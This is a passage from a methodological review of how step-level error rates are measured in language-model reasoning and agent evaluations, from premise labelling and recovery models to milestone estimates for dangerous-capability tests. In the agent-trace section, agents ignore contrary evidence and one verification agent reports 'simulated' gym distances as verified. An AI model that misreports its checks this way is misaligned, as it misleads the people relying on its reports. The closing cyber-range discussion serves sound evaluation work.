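To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve problems from four mathematics datasets and used o1-preview to produce the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the premises in 4 and with the error labels in 5. The table below gives the percentage of steps that two models labelled correctly in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

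| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it had identified | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises it had identified | 94% | 55% | 45% |

The improvement on accumulation errors is large, partly because the task changed. A model that sees all earlier steps has to choose the accumulation label itself, whereas with premise links a rule assigns it. Some of the improvement on native errors may come from the use of two checks, in addition to the removal of distracting context. A step now counts as wrong if it fails either check, which makes flags of every kind more likely. As a result, more correct steps are wrongly flagged, especially by small models. On GSM8K solutions with right answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy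 fell from 92% to 65%.

Mukherjee and colleagues care most about finding every premise, since a missing one can make a step impossible to verify. Llama 3.1 70B found over 96% of the reference premises in each dataset, but between 19% and 30% of the premises it listed were not in the reference. They consider extra premises harmless for verification, but when counting inherited errors, a needless link to a wrong step causes a correct step to be counted as an accumulation error.

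### Error rates after an error

If every step is labelled, an analyst can compare the error rate after a correct step with the rate after an error. Guo and colleagues found rates of 3.1% and 8.9% respectively, a ratio of 2.87. They must be counting only new errors, because a list that has gone wrong usually stays wrong, and including inherited errors would put the rate after an error near 100%.

The choice of standard may also help explain why Rahman and colleagues found a much wider gap in software engineering, since their count includes mistakes caused by earlier ones.

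The 3.1% is calculated over steps that follow a correct step, whether or not there was an earlier error, so it is not a conditional error rate as defined earlier. If a run goes wrong at step 2 but makes a valid move at step 3, its step 4 is counted, even though the run never reached step 4 in the sense used here.

Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce a ratio of 2.87 even if errors did not cause further errors. Guo and colleagues interpret the ratio as evidence that they do. Suppose that all tasks are equally long, that 80% have an error rate of 1% at every step and the other 20% have a rate of 12%, and that earlier errors don't affect later steps. Most errors then occur in the hard tasks, so the step after an error is usually in a hard task.

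| | After a correct step | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| Invented tasks without propagation | 3.0% | 9.3% |

A step's position in the run can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues argue that errors become more likely as a chain gets longer. If so, later steps are more likely both to be wrong and to follow a wrong step.

It can help to measure errors more than one step after an initial error. *ReCAPA* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing cascading failures in agents, defines an *error propagation rate* that compares the chance of an error k steps after an initial error with the chance when there was no initial error. A second measure describes how quickly the extra risk fades. In the invented tasks it never fades, because a hard task stays equally hard at every step. Extra risk that shrinks with distance is therefore a sign of something other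 than fixed differences between tasks. If the extra risk persists, it could come from hard tasks or from unrepaired errors.

### What inserted errors add

Experimenters can remove the effect of difficulty by inserting errors themselves, so that the same task appears with and without an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* did this with its running-total task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each five-letter word a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to the total. The researchers wrote histories of earlier turns with a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at a fixed later turn.

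Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so a long history alone reduces accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Task difficulty can't explain this further drop, since the task and the turn were the same. Earlier errors also reduced accuracy in larger models, but not in recent models that reason at length before answering. Analysts therefore can't apply an estimate of error propagation from one type of model to another.

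Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, instead measured how often an inserted error spoils the final answer. They took correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, changed a number slightly or replaced an operator with its inverse, and had the model continue from there. Errors near the end spoiled the answer most often, a pattern they call "late-stage fragility". They suggest that a model becomes more committed to its line of reasoning as it goes.

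A simpler explanation is that a late error leaves fewer steps in which to correct it. The six results fit this explanation well when sorted by the number of steps remaining after the error.

| Steps remaining after the error | Solution length and type of error | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 steps, number | 15 |
| 1 | 4 steps, number | 30 |
| 1 | 3 steps, operator | 18 |
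| 0 | 4 steps, number | 52 |
| 0 | 3 steps, operator | 57 |
| 0 | 2 steps, operator | 44 |

The size of the effect is also in doubt. An appendix to the same paper reports falls of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for wrong numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4, so position made almost no difference there. The appendix does not explain why these results differ from the main ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that late errors are worse in themselves, and it does not measure how often models make late errors of their own.

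The kind of inserted error can matter more than its position. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* classifies responses to an altered step by whether the model bypasses the alteration, corrects it, or carries it through to a wrong answer. On a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, alterations to wording carried through in 18.6% of cases. The figure was 64.5% in a later experiment on the same kind of problem, where the alterations included changes to numbers.

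The same analysis measures how many of the words and numbers found only in the altered step reappear in the continuation, and annotators could use the same check. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of these than continuations that bypassed the alteration. Without such a check, an annotator may blame an earlier error for a later one that would have happened anyway.

### Tracing errors through failed agent runs

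Agents' errors are harder to trace than arithmetic errors, because a wrong belief can persist for many steps before it affects an action. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A separate instance of Claude, a language model, read each trace in full and annotated it. Wang and colleagues have no figure for agreement with human annotators, so their percentages are provisional.

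For each run, the annotator recorded the *origin*, the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, and the *symptom*, the point where the agents gave the failing output as final or the run ended. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap from origin to symptom was 67% of the run's length.

Neither figure shows that agents are especially unreliable at the start. Dividing by the length of a failed run has the same drawbacks here as in the studies of first errors. The gap is also long partly by definition, because the symptom comes at or near the end of the run and an early origin is almost certain to be far from it.

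The study's other findings depend on reading past the first fault. In 34 of the 95 runs, the annotator found a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the failure. Fixing only the first fault might not have prevented those failures, and a first-error count would omit the second.

In 68 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One verification agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

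This complicates the validity standard. An action based on a wrong belief is an inherited error as long as the agent has no reason to doubt the belief. Once the agent's input contains contrary evidence, an annotator should mark continuing as before as a new error. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the agent first went wrong, so ignoring it was part of the original error. In the other 36, the evidence arrived later, so an annotator following this rule could mark a second error.

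Agents or tools flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and a response followed in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. No response removed the fault completely. The study could hardly have found anything else, because it covers only failed runs and follows only faults that reached the failure. If an agent had fully repaired a fault, the run would probably have succeeded, or the annotator would have chosen a different fault. The result is therefore not evidence that agents never recover. Rahman and colleagues, who did not select runs this way, found many in which the agent solved the task despite a first mistake.

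A text search, which doesn't depend on an annotator's judgment, showed that a content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, Who&When's own labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinating one. An annotator should therefore check how a run ended before looking for the agent's mistake.

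### Separate rates for erring, recovering and failing

Wang and colleagues also describe a simple model that separates the chance of making an error from the chance of recovering. At any time, a run is *clean*, *contaminated* by an error that it could still repair, or *failed* for good. Three probabilities govern each step:

- q, the chance that a clean run becomes contaminated
- r, the chance that a contaminated run recovers
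- b, the chance that a contaminated run fails

If C, X and F are the fractions of runs in the three states, then after one more step

C′ = (1 − q)C + rX

X′ = qC + (1 − r − b)X

F′ = F + bX

Their illustration uses q = 3% and b = 5%, with r set to 0 or 25%. All runs start clean. After one step, 97% are clean and 3% are contaminated, whatever the value of r. At the second step, 3% of the clean runs (2.91% of all runs) become contaminated. If no run can recover (r = 0), 95% of the runs that were already contaminated stay that way, which adds 2.85% and brings the contaminated total to 5.76%. With r at 25%, 70% of them stay contaminated, and the total is 5.01%.

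| Steps | Clean, r = 0 | Contaminated, r = 0 | Failed, r = 0 | Clean, r = 25% | Contaminated, r = 25% | Failed, r = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 93.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 20.8% | 5.5% | 88.1% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 6.2% | 89.0% | 58.0% | 5.9% | 36.1% |

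After 100 steps, 58% of runs are clean for one agent and 5% for the other. Yet both would produce the same first-error counts, because both make their first error at a rate of 3% per step. We can estimate q from first-error data, but not r or b.

To estimate r and b, an annotator has to label what happens after errors. If runs spend 400 steps in a contaminated state, recover at 100 of those steps and fail at 20, then r is 25% and b is 5%. The sample has to include successful runs, because leaving them out would discard many recoveries. The model also assumes the three probabilities are the same for every task and at every step. If tasks differ in difficulty, the estimates are averages over a changing mix of tasks.

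### When the judge is wrong

Full labelling requires many judgments, and mistakes add up. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of correct steps, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one step in a perfectly clean run of 20 steps is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46%

If labelling stops at the first flag, a false alarm leaves every later step unlabelled. In a run whose only error is at step 20, the judge would have a 44% chance of raising a false alarm before reaching it. Labelling every step limits the effect of each false alarm to one label.

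Premise links bring back part of the problem, because if the judge wrongly flags an early step, the program will mark the valid steps that depend on it as inherited errors. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds such links and checks factual claims by web search. It flags a claim when the sources conflict or when it finds no sources. That is sensible when users review each flag, but it would inflate an unreviewed error count. Error rates should therefore include only new errors, with inherited errors reported separately.

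False alarms also raise every error rate. If the true rate of new errors is h, the false-alarm rate is a, and the judge misses a fraction m of real errors, the measured rate is

h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × a

With h = 2%, a = 3% and m = 30%, the measured rate is 4.3%, and about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. An analyst who knows a and m can work backwards:

h = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − m)

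This returns 2%, but the result is sensitive to errors in measuring the judge's false-alarm rate, a. If the analyst used 2% for a instead of 3%, the same data would give an error rate of 3.4%.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* shows how to make that measurement. The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers, kept an unedited control of each, and made four other versions with a different error inserted in each. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the answer. Another replaces the correct final value with the same wrong number wherever it appears, so that the reasoning supports a wrong answer. The share of controls flagged estimates the false-alarm rate, and the share of edited versions not flagged estimates the miss rate. Some controls may contain reasoning errors despite their correct answers, so someone should read the flagged ones before counting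 them as false alarms.

Inserted errors may also be too easy to find. Using premises it supplied itself, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, but only 65% in solutions with naturally occurring errors. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same tendency across their models. A test with inserted errors is therefore likely to underestimate how many real errors a judge misses. A sample of real errors labelled by people is a better basis for m.

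### Step scorers trained on mostly correct steps

Evaluators who can't afford human labels may turn to process reward models, but many are poor at recognising errors. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for such models, found two that accepted over 95% of correct steps but caught an average of only 17% of wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several judges on the same benchmark. The last column below is calculated from those figures and assumes that false alarms are independent.

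| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Clean 20-step runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 61% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 98% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | Nearly 100% |

Qwen-PRM-7B misses more than two-thirds of wrong steps, and it would also flag at least one step in most 20-step runs that contain no errors. None of these judges is among the strongest current models, so anyone using a newer one has to measure its error rates separately.

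Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias towards acceptance partly to training data such as PRM800K, in which 73.1% of steps but only 14.2% of complete solutions are correct. *Athena* (2025), which describes another process reward model, gives a similar breakdown of PRM800K's step labels, with 76% good, 12% neutral and 12% bad.

Part of this imbalance comes from the labelling rule. Labellers usually stopped at the first wrong step, so a failed solution contributes all the correct steps before its first error but generally only one wrong step. Any later errors are missing from the labels.

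The usual training method treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question. A scorer that accepted every step in PRM800K would be right on about three-quarters of them, so training on these labels favours acceptance when a step looks plausible. Showing the scorer more errors helps only a little. When *Athena* doubled the weight of solutions with wrong steps in its own data, the accuracy of answers chosen with the scorer's help rose from 74.8% to 75.2%. A tenfold weight gave 74.9%.

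Agrawal and colleagues had more success when they trained the scorer to rank a correct step above a wrong one that followed the same earlier steps. This reduced the proportion of wrong steps it accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. To get enough of these pairs, they also used later steps from the same solution as examples of wrong next steps. Such steps may be true but premature, so a scorer trained this way may penalise skipped steps, which an annotator using the validity standard might accept.

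Another way to avoid human labels is to have a model continue from each step several times and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two flaws in these labels. A wrong step gets a high score if the model later corrects itself, and a correct step gets a low score if the model later fails. The labels therefore combine the chance of error with the chance of recovery, which full labelling is supposed to separate.

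### A labelling procedure and its costs

An evaluator who wants error rates for later steps can proceed as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of runs, including successful ones, and record how each run ended.
2. Split the traces into steps and set aside those that make no checkable claim. Chen and colleagues do this for every sentence. "Let us consider this approach" can't be false, so counting it as a correct step would only dilute the error rate.
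3. List the premises of each remaining step.
4. Judge each step against its premises and any other evidence the model had at the time. Mark it as valid or as a new error.
5. Derive the inherited errors from the links with a program.
6. If a correct solution is available, also mark whether each step is true for the original problem, to find the points where runs recover.
7. Have a second person label some of the runs independently, and mix in clean runs to measure false alarms.

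The analyst can then calculate two rates for each kind of step, one for steps whose premises were all correct and one for steps with a wrong premise. The first rate uses more data than a first-error count. In the sales task, only 560 of the 1,000 runs reached Calculate without an earlier error, but 700 had read the figures correctly. If every run continued to the end, the model had correct figures to add in all 700, including the 140 with a bad plan.

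These 140 extra additions are not quite equivalent to the other 560. As the experiments with running totals showed, errors in the history can make some models less accurate even when the current step doesn't need the wrong content. The tasks may also be harder. The analyst should compare the two groups' error rates before pooling them, and keep the groups separate if the rates differ.

Human labelling takes most of the time. Barke and colleagues needed 20 to 24 minutes per run to label agent traces. At that rate, 100 runs take about 37 hours, and a second reading of 25 of them takes another 9. If all 100 runs attempt a step with correct premises, a 20% error rate for that step would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

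A language model can do the first pass. The method of Mukherjee and colleagues needs about three queries per step, or 60 for a 20-step run. They also tried asking about every pair of steps separately, but this gave less accurate links and would take 190 queries just to identify the premises. Measuring the false-alarm rate adds little to the query cost. Fifty clean 20-step runs provide 1,000 correct steps, enough to estimate a rate of 3% to within about one percentage point, but a person has to confirm that the runs are clean.

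## Running the steps that were never reached

If an error stops a run, there are no later steps to label, so the evaluator needs new attempts at them. Making more runs is inefficient because most of them also fail early. If a fraction S of runs reach a step, getting m attempts at it takes about m/S runs.

| Share of runs that reach the step | Runs needed for 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 42% (Report in the sales task) | 238 |
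| 2% | 5,000 |
| 0.6% (step 100 at an error rate of 5% per step) | 16,000 |

Even 100 attempts leave a margin of about 10 percentage points on an error rate of 40%.

The alternative is a *supplied start*, in which the evaluator gives the model a correct state at a later step and has it begin there. Collecting 100 attempts at that step then takes 100 short runs, however rarely the model reaches it unaided.

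Without such a test, a step the model seldom reaches can easily look like one it can't do. In an experiment with security agents, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing an earlier state. In most of those failures, the agent had never reached the state it was supposed to reuse.

### Four sources of a correct state

The error rate from a supplied start depends on where the state comes from.

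| Source of the state | What the error rate describes |
|---|---|
| A reference solution up to the step | The step on any task, following someone else's correct work |
| The model's own successful runs | The step as the model's surviving runs encounter it |
| A random sample of steps with known correct states | The average step of a long task |
| A failed run with its error corrected | The step in runs that would otherwise have dropped out |

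With a *reference solution*, the engineer in the sales task can hand the model a correct average for any table and ask only for the report. This includes the 580 tables on which the model had gone wrong before Report. Suppose the engineer does this for 100 of those tables, chosen at random, and the model gets 55 of the reports wrong. The error rate for all 1,000 tables is then about

0.42 × 40% + 0.58 × 55% = 48.7%

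Without the new data, the engineer knew only that it was between 16.8% and 74.8%.

Starting from *successful runs* means saving the state whenever a run gets through a step, then restarting from the saved states. This estimates the ordinary conditional error rate with less compute than complete runs, but it can't show how the model would handle tasks on which it never gets that far. Restarts from the same state also resemble each other, so 100 restarts from seven saved states give less information than 100 runs that reached the step separately.

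The evaluator also has to decide which states count as successful. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) distinguishes states that pass a check from states that are correct. If the check misses a misread figure, the evaluator may later attribute an error made in the Read step to the Report step.

A *random sample of steps* suits tasks with too many steps to test one by one. It gives an average error rate but little information about any particular step.

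To *correct an error in place*, the evaluator replaces the wrong step in a run, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. In the run that planned to divide by four, the evaluator would change the four to a three, and the model would go on to add the figures. If the evaluator repeats this at every error, 100 runs provide 100 attempts at all four steps. The model keeps most of its own history, and the data include the tasks it finds hard. But someone has to catch each error, and if an agent has changed files or a database, the evaluator has to put those right too. (Rerunning corrected traces can also help to identify the error that decided the outcome, which is a different use.)

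### Checking whether the supplied state is a fair test

A correct state from a reference solution may be tidier than one the model would have produced. It may also lack information the model would have gathered in the earlier steps. For example, an agent that receives a finished database query hasn't seen the tables the query uses.

The length of the history also matters. In the running-total experiments, a long history alone made models less accurate, so a model that starts at turn 100 with an empty history would look too reliable. A model that starts a late step with its full token budget would also look too reliable, because a complete run would have used most of that budget by then.

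An evaluator can test for such differences at a step that many runs reach unaided. In the sales task, 700 runs reach Plan and 20% get it wrong. The engineer can supply the correct figures for the same 700 tables and see whether the error rate is again about 20%. The other 300 tables may be harder, so including them could skew the comparison. With 700 attempts in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. A mismatch at Plan is a clear warning against relying on supplied starts at Report, though a match doesn't prove that they are fair there.

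Another check is to compare states from different sources, as Liu and Qian (2026) did in *Reach or Solve?* with two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Both versions had learned by imitating demonstrations, and one had also been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Liu and Qian saved states from which the agent could finish the task in exactly two more actions. Each version continued from identical copies of these states, with the same visible history and two actions left. The table shows how often each version finished.

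| Rooms | Version that continues | From states the imitation version reached | From states the reinforcement version reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Imitation | 43.8% of 16 | 58.6% of 99 |
| New | Reinforcement | 93.8% of 16 | 96.0% of 99 |
| Familiar | Imitation | 31.6% of 19 | 53.1% of 98 |
| Familiar | Reinforcement | 57.9% of 19 | 79.6% of 98 |

Liu and Qian conclude from the results in new rooms that the origin of a state matters only to the imitation version, but 16 states are weak evidence for that. The 15-point gap has a margin of error of at least 27 points, and in familiar rooms both versions did about 22 points worse from the imitation version's states. All four comparisons point the same way, so origin probably matters somewhat. But the two versions reached these states on different tasks, so the table can't separate the effect of the state from the effect of the task.

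The experiment still shows how borrowed states can help locate a weakness. In new rooms, the imitation version got within two actions of success in only 16 of 120 runs, compared with 99 for the reinforcement version. Its overall success rate was 5.8%, which is its 13.3% chance of getting that close multiplied by its 43.8% chance of finishing from there. When it continued from the reinforcement version's states, the overall rate was 48.3%. Its main weakness was therefore in the earlier part of the task, and extra practice at finishing would have helped little.

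### A million steps estimated from ten thousand

The largest use of sampled steps so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move has practically no chance of making them all correctly.

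Before attempting the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues tested models on a random sample of 10,000 moves. The prompt contained a fixed strategy, so a program could compute the correct state before each move and the correct move. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so it was reasonable to apply an estimate from sampled moves to the whole puzzle.

The puzzle also avoids most of the problems with supplied states. In the full attempt, the model made each move in a new call that included only the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. For a sampled move, the model therefore received exactly the input it would have had in a run with no earlier errors. These problems are harder to avoid in a software project, because there are many correct ways for it to be half finished and an agent usually carries a long history of its own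 work.

The researchers used the estimates to choose a model and a voting rule. For each move, they kept asking until one answer was v votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of getting K moves right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ)^(−K)

If each vote has a 99.9% chance (p) of being correct, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and their system, which used GPT-4.1 mini, made every move correctly.

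The voting nearly failed on move 10,241, which took 18 votes, far more than any other move. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read a stack from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. A sample of 10,000 moves had less than a 1% chance of including that move. If the model had favoured the wrong answer there, more votes would only have made that answer more likely to win, and the whole attempt would have failed despite excellent average accuracy.

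The sample was also too small to rule out repeated errors on a few moves. In two passes over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice, which suggested that errors were independent. But at an error rate of around 1 in 1,000, each pass contains only about ten errors, so the sample would almost certainly miss a few moves in a million that the model tends to get wrong repeatedly. In the full attempt, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, at least until the researchers discarded overlong and badly formatted answers. When relying on sampled steps, it is therefore worth looking for unusual kinds of step and testing those separately.

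### The milestone method

Supplied starts can also help to estimate the chance of completing a task that a model almost never completes. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) proposed the *milestone method* for this purpose in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent several times at the beginning of each one with all earlier milestones already complete, and multiplied the success rates:

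P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

This is the same product as survival in the sales task, except that the factors come from separate tests. Phuong and colleagues took the starting states from human-written solutions.

Testing each milestone separately can make the estimated completion rate much more precise. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task in 0.25% of runs. In 100 complete runs, the evaluator has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and the estimated completion rate has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the standard error is 0.16 points. The two methods take a similar amount of computation, since each attempt covers only part of the task.

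Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested whether the estimates were right. They gave agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a milestone after the first began from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, with the same number of messages left.

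They graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right value for every milestone in the right order, while outcome grading counted only the final answer. The upper limit in the table is the top of the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Success rate, strict grading | Success rate, outcome grading | Expert best-of-N estimate |
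|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
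| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the measured rate fell outside the interval for only one task, Agent script. Even that may be chance, because the measured rate of 1% was a single success in 100 runs. A true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

The Agent script task also shows how much it can matter where a starting state comes from. Only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimated success rate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. With only one success in 100 runs, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the true rate.

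Under outcome grading, the measured rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. For three of those seven (Marathon pace, Collatz sequence and Secret Santa), it exceeded the upper limit by less than its own margin of error. But the milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, so the bias is hard to dismiss as sampling error.

The bias arises because agents can succeed without following the milestones. In Freon volume, 33 of the 91 runs that ended with the right answer had missed a milestone or submitted the values out of order. The milestone method treats such runs as impossible. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a natural order, and they expect the bias to be worse for open-ended work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can start in several places.

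A related bias arises when agents recover from faults. *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents solve scientific imaging problems, compares complete attempts with separate tests of the plan and of the program's modules. When the plan was sound but the modules had failed their tests, the agents still solved 8 of 22 cases, because error messages and poor images led them to fix the code. They also solved 3 of another 22 cases in which both the plan and the modules had been wrong. Multiplying the pass rates from the separate tests would miss these recoveries. It can also overestimate success, since 2 of the 7 cases with a correct plan and correct modules failed.

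### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for milestones that the agent never passed. In *expert best-of-N*, the model writes several possible next messages, a program sorts them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

1 / (i × (i + 1))

Picking the first message multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. The idea is that an agent that needs more help is less likely to succeed alone.

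The expert method is flawed because the factor for a step can never exceed 1/2, even when every message would have worked. In Double then double, the agent only has to submit 1, double it, and keep doubling. It succeeds in 96% of runs, but the expert method estimates 0.4%, the product of eight factors of 1/2. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding a trivial last step, such as printing "hello world", would halve the estimate again without making the task noticeably harder.

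The expert estimates were below the outcome rate for all ten tasks and bore little relation to it. They would have been even lower if the researchers had included failed attempts in the average. A better factor is the proportion of the model's messages that would make progress. The same researchers tried this and got 98% for Double then double, but only 24% for Freon volume, where the agent succeeds in 91% of runs. An agent can often recover from a message that an expert would reject.

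### Splitting a rare event without fixing the route

The milestone method resembles *subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities in engineering. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) explains that subset simulation replaces one rare event with a series of nested, more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. The analyst usually sets the levels so that a fixed proportion of cases passes each one. If that proportion is 10%, an event that direct simulation would produce once in 10,000 attempts takes four levels.

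Nesting protects the method from the bias that Højmark and colleagues found, because no case can skip a level. A river that is more than four metres above normal is also more than three metres above normal. Milestones aren't necessarily nested in this way, so an agent can skip one.

Two recent papers apply this family of methods to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation to find prompts and responses of increasing severity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which discards the cases below a threshold, copies the rest, varies the copies and raises the threshold. Both methods need a numerical score for how close each case is to the rare event, and such a score is hard to define for a long agent task. Using the number of milestones passed as the score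 brings back the problem of alternative routes.

### What zero successes can rule out

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network, often end with no successes. If all n runs fail and the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit is 26% after ten failures and about 3% after 100. Even a 3% rate can be unsafe, because someone who made 100 further attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

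Evaluations in this field often use few runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks called *cyber ranges* for models to attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten about 35% of the time, and its score would then be the same as that of a model with no chance of success.

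A zero also doesn't show how close the model came. Suppose one agent always completes the first nine of ten steps and fails the last, while another has a 50% chance at every step. Both will probably fail all 20 runs in a test. But one improvement could make the first agent succeed every time, while the second would need to improve at nearly every step. Evaluators can tell the two apart by starting the agents at later steps or by recording how far each run got. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* describes the latter approach, with scores based on predetermined checkpoints.

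Failures at every milestone are stronger evidence than failures of complete runs, but how much they rule out depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every one of four milestones. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would still fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, so the results can't rule out such an agent at 97.5% confidence.

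If every failure sends this agent back to the beginning, it has to pass all four milestones in a row, and the probability of that is about 1 in 16,600. If it keeps its progress, it only needs four successes, however many failures come between them. The table shows how many attempts the agent could make before the record no longer guarantees a risk of at most 1%.

| After a failure | Attempts covered by the guarantee |
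|---|---|
| The agent starts again from the beginning | 166 complete attempts at the task, or 185 attempts at single milestones |
| The agent keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 attempts at single milestones |

An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone would complete the task 98% of the time if it could make 100 attempts at single milestones without losing progress. The same 40 failures are therefore compatible with near-certain success for an agent that keeps trying and can save its work. The difference between starting over and keeping progress remains in much larger tests. To show that an agent making a million attempts at single milestones has at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of completing the task, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures without a success if the agent always starts over, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

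These guarantees also assume that the agent's chances of success in real use are never better than they were from the prepared states, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the *transport assumption* and stress that the tests don't check it. It fails if attempts at different milestones share a hidden cause. Suppose one network in ten lacks a security patch, and an agent passes both milestones of an attack when the patch is missing and neither when it is present. Testing the milestones separately on randomly chosen networks would give each a 10% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives the attack a 1% chance of success, but the agent would actually succeed against 10% of networks. The guarantees also exclude alternative routes, which were the main source of error in the tests by Højmark and colleagues.

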